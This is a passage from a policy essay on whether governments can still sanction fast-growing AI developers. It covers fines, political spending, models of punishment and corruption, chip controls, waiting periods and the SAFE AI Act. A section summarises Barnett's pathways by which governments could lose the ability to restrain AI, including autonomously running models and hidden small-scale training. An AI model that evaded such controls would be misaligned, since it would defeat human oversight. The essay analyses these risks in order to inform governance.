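If computing power stays the same, doing research two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Easy discoveries also run out sooner, so Cotra estimates that it takes about ten times as much. As under Gan's square-root rule, a shortage of chips could therefore hold China back even if its AI systems were just as good.

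Access to better models can also speed up research. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment in which participants had eight hours to make a training program run faster. Those using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those using an older model, Opus 4.6, achieved in eight. A developer that kept its best model for its own researchers could gain a similar advantage, at least on tasks like this one.

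Analysts disagree about whether the acceleration will continue. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) expects AI that could replace human AI researchers to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. But METR's Thomas Kwa argues that work other than coding can limit the benefit of faster coding. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and nothing else speeds up, even instant coding only doubles output.

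Faster research also does not show that one company is pulling away, because its rivals may be speeding up too. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate of the acceleration was 1.4 instead of 1.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That could mean that Anthropic is gaining on the others, but METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may instead have been too low, or that its rivals may tune their models more closely to the tests.

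A follower can fall further behind in capability even if its lag in months stays the same. If progress is now twice as fast, a four-month lag covers as much progress as eight months did before. The leader pulls ahead this way in Davidson's argument, though the gap here is in capability and may not carry over to the wider economy.

### Better AI, more output and the power to resist

A country can have the best AI without producing much more than its rivals. Better models might double the speed of software research within months, but power stations and factories take longer to build, and foreign customers may get much of the benefit. A six-month lead in AI would become a large lead in output only if it lasted long enough, or robots multiplied fast enough, for physical production to catch up with the software.

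Greater output does not guarantee the power to coerce others, either. The US economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and perhaps a thousand times the size of North Korea's, but the US cannot dominate either country because both have nuclear weapons. A much richer country might eventually develop a defence against those weapons, though Patell and Guest doubt that AI could overcome nuclear deterrence. A small nuclear-armed state could therefore resist some forms of coercion without outgrowing anyone. A leader in AI could also remain vulnerable to a country that supplies its chips or machines. The strength ratio q in the growth model combines all these factors, so an enforcer should not estimate it from test scores or national income alone.

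An AI company can be far ahead in capability and still have little power to resist a government that controls the territory where its data centres stand. That government would have strong security reasons to intervene before the company outgrew it. In Davidson's scenario, the company therefore has to hold the government off for months or years by lobbying, fighting in court and making officials depend on its services.

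## Do AI companies' gains already make them harder to sanction?

AI companies' growth has weakened some sanctions and made others more painful to impose, but as of late 2026 governments can still act against the leading companies. The largest fixed fines are now trivial compared with the biggest developers' revenue, and a ban would hurt customers, suppliers and investors as well as the company. Even so, US agencies have investigated two of the leading developers this year and blacklisted one of them.

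Many of the figures below are Anthropic's, because it published its accounts before selling shares in November. They don't show whether Anthropic breaks safety rules, since a company can become large while following all of them.

### Fines against revenue

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will require AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The largest fine for a first violation is $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (AP, *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*, 2026), or about $1 million every eight minutes.

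A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company the law covers. For a company with annual revenue of $68 billion, four times Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter, it is 0.0015%. A fine that small may still lead a company to publish a document, which costs little, but it is unlikely to deter a company from hiding an incident that could drive away customers or spoil a share sale.

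The EU AI Act's limit of 3% of turnover would allow a fine of about $2 billion for a company with revenue of $68 billion. But the Act uses turnover from the preceding financial year, so the limit lags behind the turnover of a fast-growing company. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was about 13 times that of a year earlier. If turnover grows 13-fold between the year that sets the limit and the year of the fine, the maximum fine is 0.23% of current turnover.

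Whether even a full 3% deters depends on what the company gains by breaking the rule. Suppose that skipping safety work lets it release every product two weeks earlier, and that its revenue multiplies by G each year. Its revenue on any given date is then higher by

```
G^(2/52) − 1
```

If revenue doubles every year, the head start adds 2.7%, so a 3% fine every year would slightly outweigh it. If revenue grows 13-fold, the head start adds 10%, more than three times the fine. Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*), so 10% is probably too high for it now.

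Investors also care about much more than this year's revenue. On Anthropic's first day of trading, its market value fell from $2.01 trillion around noon to about $1.75 trillion at the close, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). A $2 billion fine is less than 1% of that drop. In Han and colleagues' race model, fines on current income also had little effect when most of the money came from winning the market.

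### Who else a sanction would hurt

A regulator can hurt a company more by keeping it out of the market, but it then has to consider everyone who relies on that company. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*, but the number of users is a poor measure of dependence, because someone who asks a chatbot for recipes would barely miss it, while a company that uses one to run its accounts might have to stop work.

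Customers can also switch to a rival if its models are about as good, so banning one developer would hurt the public much less than banning all of them. If a defector pulled far ahead of its competitors, customers would lose more by switching, so the harm from punishing it would grow with its lead as well as its size.

Suppliers and investors have more money at stake. AP reported that Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing and infrastructure, including $70 billion in the next 12 months. The total is about 13 years of Anthropic's revenue at the third quarter's rate. Amazon and Google each hold a stake worth more than $100 billion, according to Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share*. Both supply Anthropic with computing power. A sanction that reduced Anthropic's closing market value by a tenth would cost its shareholders $175 billion, more than 80 times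 the $2 billion fine. Some of those shareholders are powerful companies that could lobby against such a sanction.

Borrowing could spread the harm further. Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026) reported that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue over $300 billion of bonds that year. The Bank warned that the way companies finance AI makes stress in one area more likely to spread. A government might therefore spare a large AI company to contain the damage, as it does when it rescues a large bank.

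But AI companies depend on others too. Anthropic lost $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026, or about $10 billion without a $94 billion accounting adjustment. A company that spends more than it earns needs investors to keep funding it and suppliers to keep delivering chips. In Colnaghi and colleagues' model, the side that needs the other less has more power, and by that standard such a company is weaker than its market value suggests. A government that frightened off its investors or stopped its chip deliveries could do far more damage to it than the largest fine.

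### What political money bought in 2026

Companies can also use their gains to influence who writes and enforces the rules. By late September, AI companies, executives and investors had given over $180 million to super PACs (groups that can spend unlimited amounts on elections) and to groups that do not disclose their donors, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats in the 2026 elections (Stan, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, 2026). Anthropic takes in about that much revenue in ten hours, so the industry could afford to spend much more.

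The AI industry's election spending had poor results. Leading the Future, the largest network, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Groups linked to it spent $4.8 million backing a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. In the closest races, most Republicans backed by either side of the industry also lost. On the same night, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

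A week before the election, Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Much of the rest went to primaries, and Leading the Future's later spending went mostly to safe seats. Spending on a candidate who was going to win anyway does not change who sits in Congress, but it may earn goodwill before votes on AI bills.

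AI companies are also divided over regulation. Public First, a rival network with significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. In a New York primary, it spent about $15 million supporting Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, while Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him. Bores lost to another candidate who campaigned on AI safety. Developers' gains can fund campaigns for stricter rules as well as weaker ones, though a company may favour rules that burden its rivals more than itself.

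AI companies' lobbying is growing from a low base. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter, 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). Meta spent $5.9 million, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). Two older companies, Google and Microsoft, spent around $6.5 million and $5 million in the first half of the year, about the same as in earlier years, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*.

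Spending records also miss some forms of influence. Barnett cites a case in which an AI company apparently funded an AI-generated news site to discredit its critics.

### When a stronger authority makes bribery worse

Donations and lobbying are legal and do not guarantee that an enforcer will overlook violations. Bribery is the extreme case, and *Corruption Drives the Emergence of Civil Society* (Abdallah, Sayed and colleagues, 2013) models how it affects punishment.

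In their model, groups of five from a population of 100 play a public goods game, in which contributing costs 1 and the pot is tripled. Players can also stay out for a small fixed payment. Three of the strategies matter most:

- *Peer-punishers* contribute and fine defectors themselves.
- *Pool-punishers* contribute and pay 0.7 to a central authority. The authority fines everyone who does not fund it, including peer-punishers.
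- *Corruptors* contribute nothing and pay the authority a bribe of 0.35 to escape its fines.

A player gets back three fifths of its own contribution, so the two strategies that deal with the authority compare as follows:

```
pool-punisher's net cost:   1 − 3/5 + 0.7 = 1.1
corruptor's cost:           0.35
```

Corruptors do better than pool-punishers, however large the authority's fines are. Peer-punishers don't take bribes, so they can stop corruptors. Four peer-punishers in a group each take 0.7 from a corruptor, and the total loss of 2.8 makes corruption a losing strategy.

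But a harsh central authority drives the peer-punishers out. Suppose one pool-punisher appears in a population of peer-punishers. Each of the 99 others has a 4 in 99 chance of being grouped with it in any round, so a central fine of B costs each of them 4B/99 on average. The pool-punisher earns more than they do, and its strategy starts to spread, when

```
4B/99 > 0.7,   which gives   B > 17.3
```

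Several players can randomly become pool-punishers at once, so a smaller fine can have the same effect. In Abdallah and colleagues' simulations, peer-punishers largely maintained cooperation when the fine was 0.7, but cooperation deteriorated when it was 7.

The table shows how common each strategy is in the long run. Its last column adds *hybrid punishers*, who fund the authority and also fine defectors themselves, without being fined for doing so.

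| Share of the population | Weak central fines | Strong central fines | Strong fines with hybrid punishers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All who contribute | 95% | 49% | 98% |
| Peer-punishers | 93% | 10% | under 1% |
| Pool-punishers | 1% | 35% | 1% |
| Hybrid punishers | none | none | 96% |
| Corruptors | 1% | 19% | 1% |
| Ordinary defectors | 2% | 11% | under 1% |
| Players who stay out | 2% | 20% | 1% |

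Strong central punishment is harmful here only because it eliminates the other punishers. For AI, those could include US states, rival companies and people who sue after an accident. A national regulator that worked alongside them would resemble the last column. If it replaced them, as under the single rulebook that Leading the Future wants, the result would be closer to the middle column, because a company would have only one enforcer to win over.

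The model probably makes harsh fines look worse than they are, because the bribe stays at 0.35 however large the fine is. An official who can threaten a larger fine could presumably demand a larger bribe. The model also leaves out wealth, so a corruptor never becomes rich enough to buy more influence than anyone else.

### When the powerful can subvert the courts

*The Injustice of Inequality* (Glaeser, Scheinkman and Shleifer, 2002) does include unequal power. In its model, one party can harm another, the victim can sue, and both can try to bribe the judge. A party's power, Z, is how much it can hurt a judge who takes its bribe and then rules against it. V is the value the judge places on making the right decision.

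A bribe larger than Z is useless, because the judge could keep it, rule the other way and still come out ahead after being punished. The victim can therefore offer at most its own Z. The offender has to beat that offer and also overcome the judge's honesty, so it wins if

```
Z_offender − Z_victim > V
```

Suppose V is 30, the offender's power is 40 and the victim's is 20. The gap of 20 is less than V, so the victim wins. If both parties double in power, the gap grows to 40 and the offender wins, even though it is still twice as strong as the victim. As with Hirshleifer's difference form, a sanction may stop working even if both parties grow at the same rate.

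This kind of failure can be hard to see. If everyone knows how honest the judges are, victims who expect to lose do not sue, and potential offenders who expect to lose do no harm. No cases reach court, whether the law is working perfectly or protecting nobody from the strong. A lack of sanctions against AI companies would be equally hard to interpret.

Weak courts can worsen inequality. Only people who can protect their investments will invest, so the powerful get richer. They also have more reason to buy media outlets and political connections, or to merge into larger groups.

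Glaeser and colleagues apply the model to the United States between 1865 and 1900, when railway owners fighting over the Erie Railroad bribed judges and the New York legislature on a large scale. Later governments reversed much of this with antitrust laws, regulation and higher taxes, a recovery that Glaeser and colleagues credit to the underlying strength of American democracy. In Russia in the 1990s, the winners of privatisation bought newspapers and television stations and used their influence to block further legal reforms. The American case is encouraging, but the reforms took decades, and a government would have less time to respond to a defector that doubled in strength every year.

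*Securing Property Rights*, by Glaeser, Ponzetto and Shleifer, models a mine that can pollute a farm and subvert law enforcement. It finds that forbidding the pollution works better than making the mine pay for it afterwards. The model covers disputes between private parties, so it fits a small firm suing a large AI developer better than it fits a government regulating one.

### Governments can still punish

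No AI company has the power over American courts that the railway owners had. In October, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, subpoenaed two of the leading developers, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reported that the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives on the day the company was pitching its shares to investors.

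The FTC's investigation, which is not yet a sanction, did not keep investors away. Less than a month later, Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising about $81 billion in the largest share offering ever. Investors may have expected the FTC to find nothing serious, or to impose a penalty the company could easily pay.

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The dispute began when Anthropic sought assurances that the government would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). An appeals court upheld the designation two to one in September. In August, a court in California had ruled that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, according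 to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Anthropic listed its conflict with the Trump administration as a risk to investors, according to AFP's *Anthropic Unveils IPO Filing Showing Soaring Sales And AI Risks* (2026).

The case is evidence that the US government can still impose a serious sanction on one of the world's most valuable AI companies. But the government punished the company for seeking limits on how its AI could be used. If developers expect such treatment, restraint puts them at a greater disadvantage, which raises the alignment tax. Some sanctions require a strong state, but a strong state enforces safety only if its leaders want it to.

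Neither case tests whether the government would punish a company it could not replace. Several other developers offer comparable models, so the Pentagon had alternatives.

### How governments could lose the option to restrain AI

Even a government that still has its courts and police may be unable to restrain AI if it cannot find the people building it. To examine this problem, Barnett describes the rules a government might one day want to impose and asks what could make them unworkable.

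Under his proposed regime, states would ban training runs above a set amount of computing power. They would move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, and restrict research that would let developers get around the limit. States would verify each other's compliance. People could keep using existing AI systems, because those are not yet catastrophically dangerous.

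He identifies 15 pathways by which governments could lose this option, in four groups:

| Group | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of hardware fails | Developers defeat chip monitoring | Governments lose track of existing chips or of new production | |
| Training limits stop working | | Developers train across many small sites; research restrictions fail | Algorithms improve; new methods need less training |
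| Dangerous models exist | | | Someone develops one, releases one, or releases one that can run autonomously |
| Politics prevents restraint | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspection; nobody will enforce the rules | Society comes to depend on AI; geopolitics changes | |

The political pathways are easier to reverse than most of the technical ones, but they reinforce each other. Barnett expects companies' influence to make society's dependence on AI a bigger obstacle, and that dependence to make the companies' influence harder to resist. Lobbying could also do permanent damage by delaying rules until it is too late to block one of the irreversible pathways.

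Dangerous models are in the last column because, as Barnett notes, a model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Developers also make many copies during training, and nobody knows how to prove to another country that every copy is gone. Once a dangerous model existed, governments would have to watch how people used even small clusters of chips.

Barnett warns that governments may miss a point of no return because of similar gaps in knowledge. Nobody can predict a model's exact capabilities before its developer trains it, or reliably measure whether it could drive dangerous AI research on its own. Enforcers could estimate a large company's growth from its accounts, but they have no comparable figure for how close the world is to a model that cannot be contained.

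He is less worried that governments would refuse to enforce an agreement, because leaders frightened enough to restrain their own developers would probably also act against violators. That is plausible for the leaders who sign the agreement, but their successors might be less frightened.

### Strong defectors and hidden defectors

The enforcement window can therefore close in two ways. In the growth model, one defector becomes too strong to punish, even though the enforcer knows where to find it. In many of Barnett's pathways, defectors become so numerous and well hidden that the enforcer can't find them all, though each is small enough to punish easily.

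A dangerous training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 1,200 in four years and 140 in six if algorithmic progress cut the number threefold a year, the lowest estimate Barnett cites. At the highest estimate, a 60-fold reduction each year, it would need only 28 in two years. Very few organisations can assemble 100,000 chips, and a site that size is hard to hide. Many more could obtain 28 chips, and inspectors would have little chance of finding them.

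A fine or a ban that weakened the largest developer would help with the first problem but do almost nothing about the second. Measures against hidden defectors could strengthen the largest companies. Barnett recommends keeping chip production among a few companies and selling fewer chips directly to small buyers, who would instead rent computing power from large data centres. Governments would then know where the chips were, but more customers would depend on the few companies that owned them.

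Most AI computing power is still in relatively few large data centres, so governments know where most of it is. But Barnett points to smuggling, legal chip exports and published research on training across many sites as trends that could change this. None of these trends depends on a single company outgrowing the state.

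## What could keep sanctions effective against a growing defector?

Enforcers can join forces, tie penalties to the defector's size, arrange sanctions in advance, or slow the defector's growth. In the growth model's main example, halving the growth gap gains far more time than doubling the enforcer's strength. Europe already has fines that increase with the target's size, but measures to slow AI developers directly are still proposals in the United States.

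### Coalitions against the strong

A coalition is stronger than its individual members, and each member may also lose less by punishing as part of a group. In Feng and colleagues' game, a complier loses the same amount for every defector it punishes, however many others join in. *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare* (Boyd, Gintis and Bowles, 2010) assumes instead that the punishers' total loss per defector falls as more of them take part. Suppose a lone punisher would lose 8 units, and the total loss is 8 divided by the number of punishers. Two punishers then lose 4 units in total, or 2 each, and four lose 2 units in total, or 0.5 each.

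Punishers in this model also avoid acting alone. Each first accepts a small loss to signal that it is willing to punish, and they punish only if enough others signal too. Boyd and colleagues found that punishers could spread even when rare, as long as they met each other slightly more often than they would by chance, and that groups ended up better off. Many treaties similarly take effect only after a set number of states ratify them.

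A coalition is harder to sustain when the defector keeps growing. If the cost of punishing also rises in proportion to the strength ratio q, then to keep the cost per member constant, the coalition has to double its membership each time the defector grows fourfold. If the defector's strength doubled every year, a coalition of four would have to grow to 16 members within four years. Only a few states have much power over AI development, so the coalition would soon run out of useful recruits.

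*On the evolutionary origins of the egalitarian syndrome* (Gavrilets, 2012) models why bystanders might help a weak individual when a stronger one takes its resources. Helping can benefit the bystander because members of a group compete with each other. Suppose three members hold 1, 2 and 3 units of food, and each member's success is proportional to the square of what it holds. The middle member has 4/14, or 29%, of the group's total success. If the strongest takes the weakest's unit, they hold 0, 2 and 4, and the middle member's share drops to 4/20, or 20%, even though it still has 2 units.

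Gavrilets showed that a tendency to help victims can evolve for this selfish reason and greatly reduce inequality. The incentive is strongest in small groups, which is encouraging for an industry with few leading developers. But the result holds only if coalitions are very effective against bullies, so it doesn't apply once a defector is stronger than all the others combined.

Such coalitions may form suddenly. *The emergence of egalitarianism in a model of early human societies* (Calmettes and Weiss, 2017) models individuals who want to dominate and resent being dominated. As their capacity for language develops, gossip helps them combine against whoever is on top, until a coalition of the whole group abruptly takes over. Hierarchy returns as groups get larger. *Dynamics of Alliance Formation and the Egalitarian Revolution* (Gavrilets, Duenez-Guzman and Vose, 2008) also connects equality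 with an alliance of the whole group. In AI, public reports of safety incidents might serve the same function as gossip by showing potential enforcers that others share their concerns.

Defectors can coordinate too. In *Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space* (García and Traulsen, 2019), players could adopt any strategy, including punishing cooperators. Coordinated punishment of defectors emerged, but players could undermine it by coordinating to punish cooperators.

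### How followers lose the power to resist

*An evolutionary model explaining the Neolithic transition from egalitarianism to leadership and despotism* (Powers and Lehmann, 2014) describes how equality can end. At first, people follow leaders voluntarily because they help them produce more, for example by organising the building of an irrigation system. The surplus lets the group grow, and the larger group crowds out people who could have lived nearby without a leader. If moving away is also hard, leaders can keep more of the surplus for themselves.

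For example, suppose a person produces 10 units alone and 16 in a group with a leader. If a follower would lose 1 unit by leaving, the leader must let each follower keep at least 9 and can take up to 7. If a follower would lose 6 by leaving, the leader can take up to 12. If the group then grows until a person alone can produce only 6, the leader can take everything.

*Modelling transitions between egalitarian, dynamic leader and absolutist power structures* (Bryden, Silverman and Powers, 2022) similarly argues that food storage or weapons could have moved societies toward a single long-term leader by letting one person control large quantities of resources. Data centres might have the same effect. These models are of early human societies, so they can only suggest how states might behave.

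Governments could keep alternatives to any AI company they might have to sanction. Punishing a company would do them less harm if they made it easy to move data and tools to a rival and kept critical services able to run without any one company's models. This would be much easier to arrange before they depended on a defector than after.

### Penalties that grow with the target

American proposals still rely on fixed fines. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* describes a House discussion draft from June 2026 that, like state laws, would set penalties of $1 million to $3 million. The EU's fine of up to 3% of turnover grows with the company, but it lags behind when growth is fast and does not account for the future profits that investors care about.

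The legal scholar John Coffee proposed a way around both problems in 1981. Under an *equity fine*, a company would pay in newly issued shares instead of cash. Anthropic closed its first day of trading at a value of $1.75 trillion. At that valuation, 3% of the company would be worth $52.5 billion, about 26 times as much as 3% of its annual revenue. The penalty would rise with investors' expectations. But the company would lose no cash or chips, so an equity fine could deter it without slowing it down. Neither the EU AI Act nor New York's RAISE Act provides for equity fines.

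Liability ties the penalty to the harm. Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, wants product liability to discipline AI instead of an approval regime. The EU's strict liability rules, which make producers pay for harm from defective products even if they were not negligent, start to apply on 9 December. But a liable company can't lose more than it owns. If a model had a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of harm, the expected harm would be $100 billion, but a company worth $1.75 trillion would expect to lose at most $17.5 billion. A richer company has more to lose, so growth makes this sanction stronger, provided courts can still collect.

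Losing access to a market also hurts a large company more than a small one, but it may be a one-time loss that doesn't slow the company's later growth. If a company's revenue doubles every year and a ban closes off a quarter of its sales, the company needs about five months to make up the loss, assuming its other markets keep growing as before. Enforcers would have to combine the ban with other measures to stop the company from outgrowing them.

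Denying a developer chips slows its growth for as long as the shortage lasts. If research depends equally on labour and computing power, as in Cotra's simplified formula, halving a developer's computing power slows its research by 29%. The US already restricts exports of advanced chips to China, but some still get through. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes congressional hearings in December about the diversion of Nvidia chips to China through a company called Megaspeed. Even if no chips got through, a developer would keep those it already has, so restrictions have less effect if the enforcer waits until the developer has built up a large stock.

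### Sanctions arranged in advance

Automatic triggers let sanctions start sooner, because enforcers spend less time gathering support, arguing about evidence and waiting for each other. They don't make the enforcers stronger or extend the period in which sanctions can work.

The Iran nuclear deal had such a trigger, known as *snapback*. Under a 2015 UN resolution, any state in the deal could report serious Iranian violations to the Security Council. Earlier UN sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so the veto, which usually lets a member block sanctions, could instead guarantee their return. Britain, France and Germany started the process in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later, although Russia and China disputed their legality.

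A 1991 American banking law ties sanctions to numerical thresholds instead of votes. Regulators have to impose tighter restrictions as a bank's capital shrinks. When capital falls to 2% of assets, they generally have 90 days to take over the bank or justify doing something else. Congress passed the law after regulators had let failing savings banks stay open for years, which made the eventual losses much larger.

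An AI law could similarly stop deliveries of new chips to a developer that refused an inspection. In the growth model's main example, an enforcer that discovers a violation after one year and takes two more years to act misses the deadline by about two months. If a trigger starts sanctions within three months of the discovery, the same penalty removes the defector's strength in seven months.

It is difficult to find a trigger that is both hard to dispute and hard to avoid. A refused inspection is easy to recognise, but a dangerous capability isn't, and a company could keep its test scores just below a published limit. False alarms would also hurt actors that comply, so automatic triggers are better suited to sanctions that a government can reverse, such as withholding chips, than to sabotage or an attack. Politicians can also repeal a trigger or grant an exemption, and a large company would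 have a strong incentive to ask them to.

### Slowing the growth of every developer

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes legislation that would limit growth itself, with "speed limits" to prevent AI from improving itself without restraint. After training a significantly more capable model, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. The plan would also block training or deployment if safety had not kept up with capability. Parekh notes that the plan would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

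Waiting before using each new model slows a developer more when each model speeds up research more. Suppose a developer finishes a model every four months, and each makes research 20% faster. With a two-month wait, the developer uses the older model for half of each cycle, so its research is about 8% slower on average than it would otherwise be. If each model doubled research speed, the loss would be 25%. In the main example, cutting the growth gap by about 8% would make the deadline for sanctions nearly five months later, and cutting it by 25% would make it 18 months later.

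A more detailed estimate of the delay is also modest. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) applies the wait to the AI Futures Project's latest model of how AI speeds up its own development. In that model, a 60-day wait delays artificial superintelligence (ASI) by about four months, and a 14-day wait delays it by 37 days. The delays are short because developers would carry on with their best existing AI model, which is only slightly behind. Amodei argued in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but Gould and Bostock conclude that his current proposals would not delay ASI that long.

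If every developer has to wait, a defector gains less on its government but no less on its rivals, whereas if only compliers wait, the defector's advantage grows. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait by itself and delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei regards six weeks as a lot when leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's restraint could help a less careful rival catch up, which is a good reason for Amodei to want a law. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his argument: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law."

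An American law would still not bind Chinese developers. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Because that is far longer than the American lead over China, he thinks it would probably require an international agreement. He wants developers to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate one. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build AI first and the world would lose great benefits.

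### What the SAFE AI Act would allow

The strongest American proposal is the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by two Democrats and one Republican. Hashim and colleagues report that it would let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation require developers to set and keep to limits on how fast capabilities grow, or on the inputs used to develop them. The centre could also require a minimum level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

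Limits on inputs would be easier to check than limits on capabilities, but they would have to tighten as algorithms improved. Suppose the centre wanted effective computing power, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms, to grow no more than twofold a year. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, developers would have to cut their computing power by a third every year. A limit that let computing power double each year would let effective computing power grow sixfold.

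The draft also includes civil penalties and emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). The emergency authority would apply almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to take effect. In the growth model's main example, that delay would use up more than half of the 2.85 years available for starting a fixed sanction.

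Congress has two other serious bills on frontier AI. The MONITOR Act would require government approval before developers release an advanced model, while the FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Both would let the government block dangerous models. None of the three is law. Parekh notes that Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January, which may help a bill pass, but it would still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house.

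### Regulatory capture

Sacks calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry's dominant companies use regulation to serve themselves. He mainly argues that large developers can absorb fixed compliance costs that would overwhelm the makers of small custom models. A $10 million audit would cost about 0.015% of annual revenue for a company with $68 billion in revenue, but 2% for one with $500 million. If such costs slowed the followers more than the leader, a safety law could widen the growth gap it was meant to close.

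This objection is weaker against the waiting period than against audits, because the companies with the best models would wait longest, giving competitors time to catch up. Amodei's plan would also exempt developers far from the frontier. But VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates also worry about small models, especially those users can download and modify. An exemption that protects start-ups from excessive costs can therefore leave some defectors outside the rule.

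Capture would be more serious if AI companies wrote the rules they have to follow. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to trusting the industry to police itself and points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) criticises a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers. He considers it weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thinks it might have made the release of a dangerous model harder to stop. In his November outline, Amodei asks for more, including government power to block training and releases. Lawmakers could adopt those powers without using Anthropic's wording.

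A coalition of advocacy groups reached a similar conclusion in a letter to Senate leaders, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The coalition asked Congress to make independent audits mandatory and to give the government, rather than AI companies, the power to set binding standards. Government standards would reduce the companies' control over the rules, but they would not make compliance cheaper for small developers.

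### How the US broke up Standard Oil

Enforcers have sometimes subdued a company after it became dominant. By about 1880, John D. Rockefeller's Standard Oil controlled roughly 90% of American oil refining. In 1892, Ohio's supreme court ordered the company's Ohio branch to leave the trust that held the group together, but the group later reorganised under New Jersey's more permissive laws. In 1907, a federal judge fined a subsidiary $29 million for accepting illegal railway discounts, but an appeals court overturned it the next year. In May 1911, the Supreme Court finally upheld an order that split the group into 34 companies.

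The federal government succeeded because it had a suitable law, the Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890, and authority across state borders that Ohio lacked. The journalist Ida Tarbell had turned many people against Standard, and a new federal agency, the Bureau of Corporations, had investigated the company's dealings with railways. Presidents Roosevelt and Taft were willing to pursue the case. Standard could not move its American refineries and pipelines abroad. The public had little to lose from the break-up because the separate companies could keep supplying oil.

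The government also had time to pursue its case, because Standard was still enormous but no longer outgrowing its competitors. Rivals such as Gulf and Texaco had grown after the discovery of new oil fields, and Standard's share of refining had fallen to about 64% by 1911. The federal lawsuit took four and a half years from filing to final judgment. A defector that doubled in strength every year would become about 23 times as strong in that time.

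Breaking up an AI developer might not make its technology safer. Each new company could keep a copy of the same model, so the government would have to watch several developers and might set off another race. Breaking up an American leader could also help its Chinese rivals. The harm from high oil prices was largely reversible, but a dangerous model could spread before an antitrust case reached court.

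The breakup of Standard Oil shows that a sanction can reduce a company's power without making its owners poorer. Shareholders received shares in the new companies, many of which rose sharply in value, and Rockefeller became richer. Enforcers of an AI safety rule might likewise separate a developer's data centres from its research business. The developer's investors would resist less if they kept the value of both.

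### Who would restrain the enforcer?

An enforcer strong enough to restrain every AI developer might itself be impossible to restrain. It could deny chips to companies that criticised it, or keep the most capable models for its own police and armed forces. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that a government may punish a developer for seeking limits. Diekmann and Przepiorka suggest that centralised punishment may have originated in groups that left punishment to their strongest member. Leaving enforcement to one powerful state would also make that state harder to oppose.

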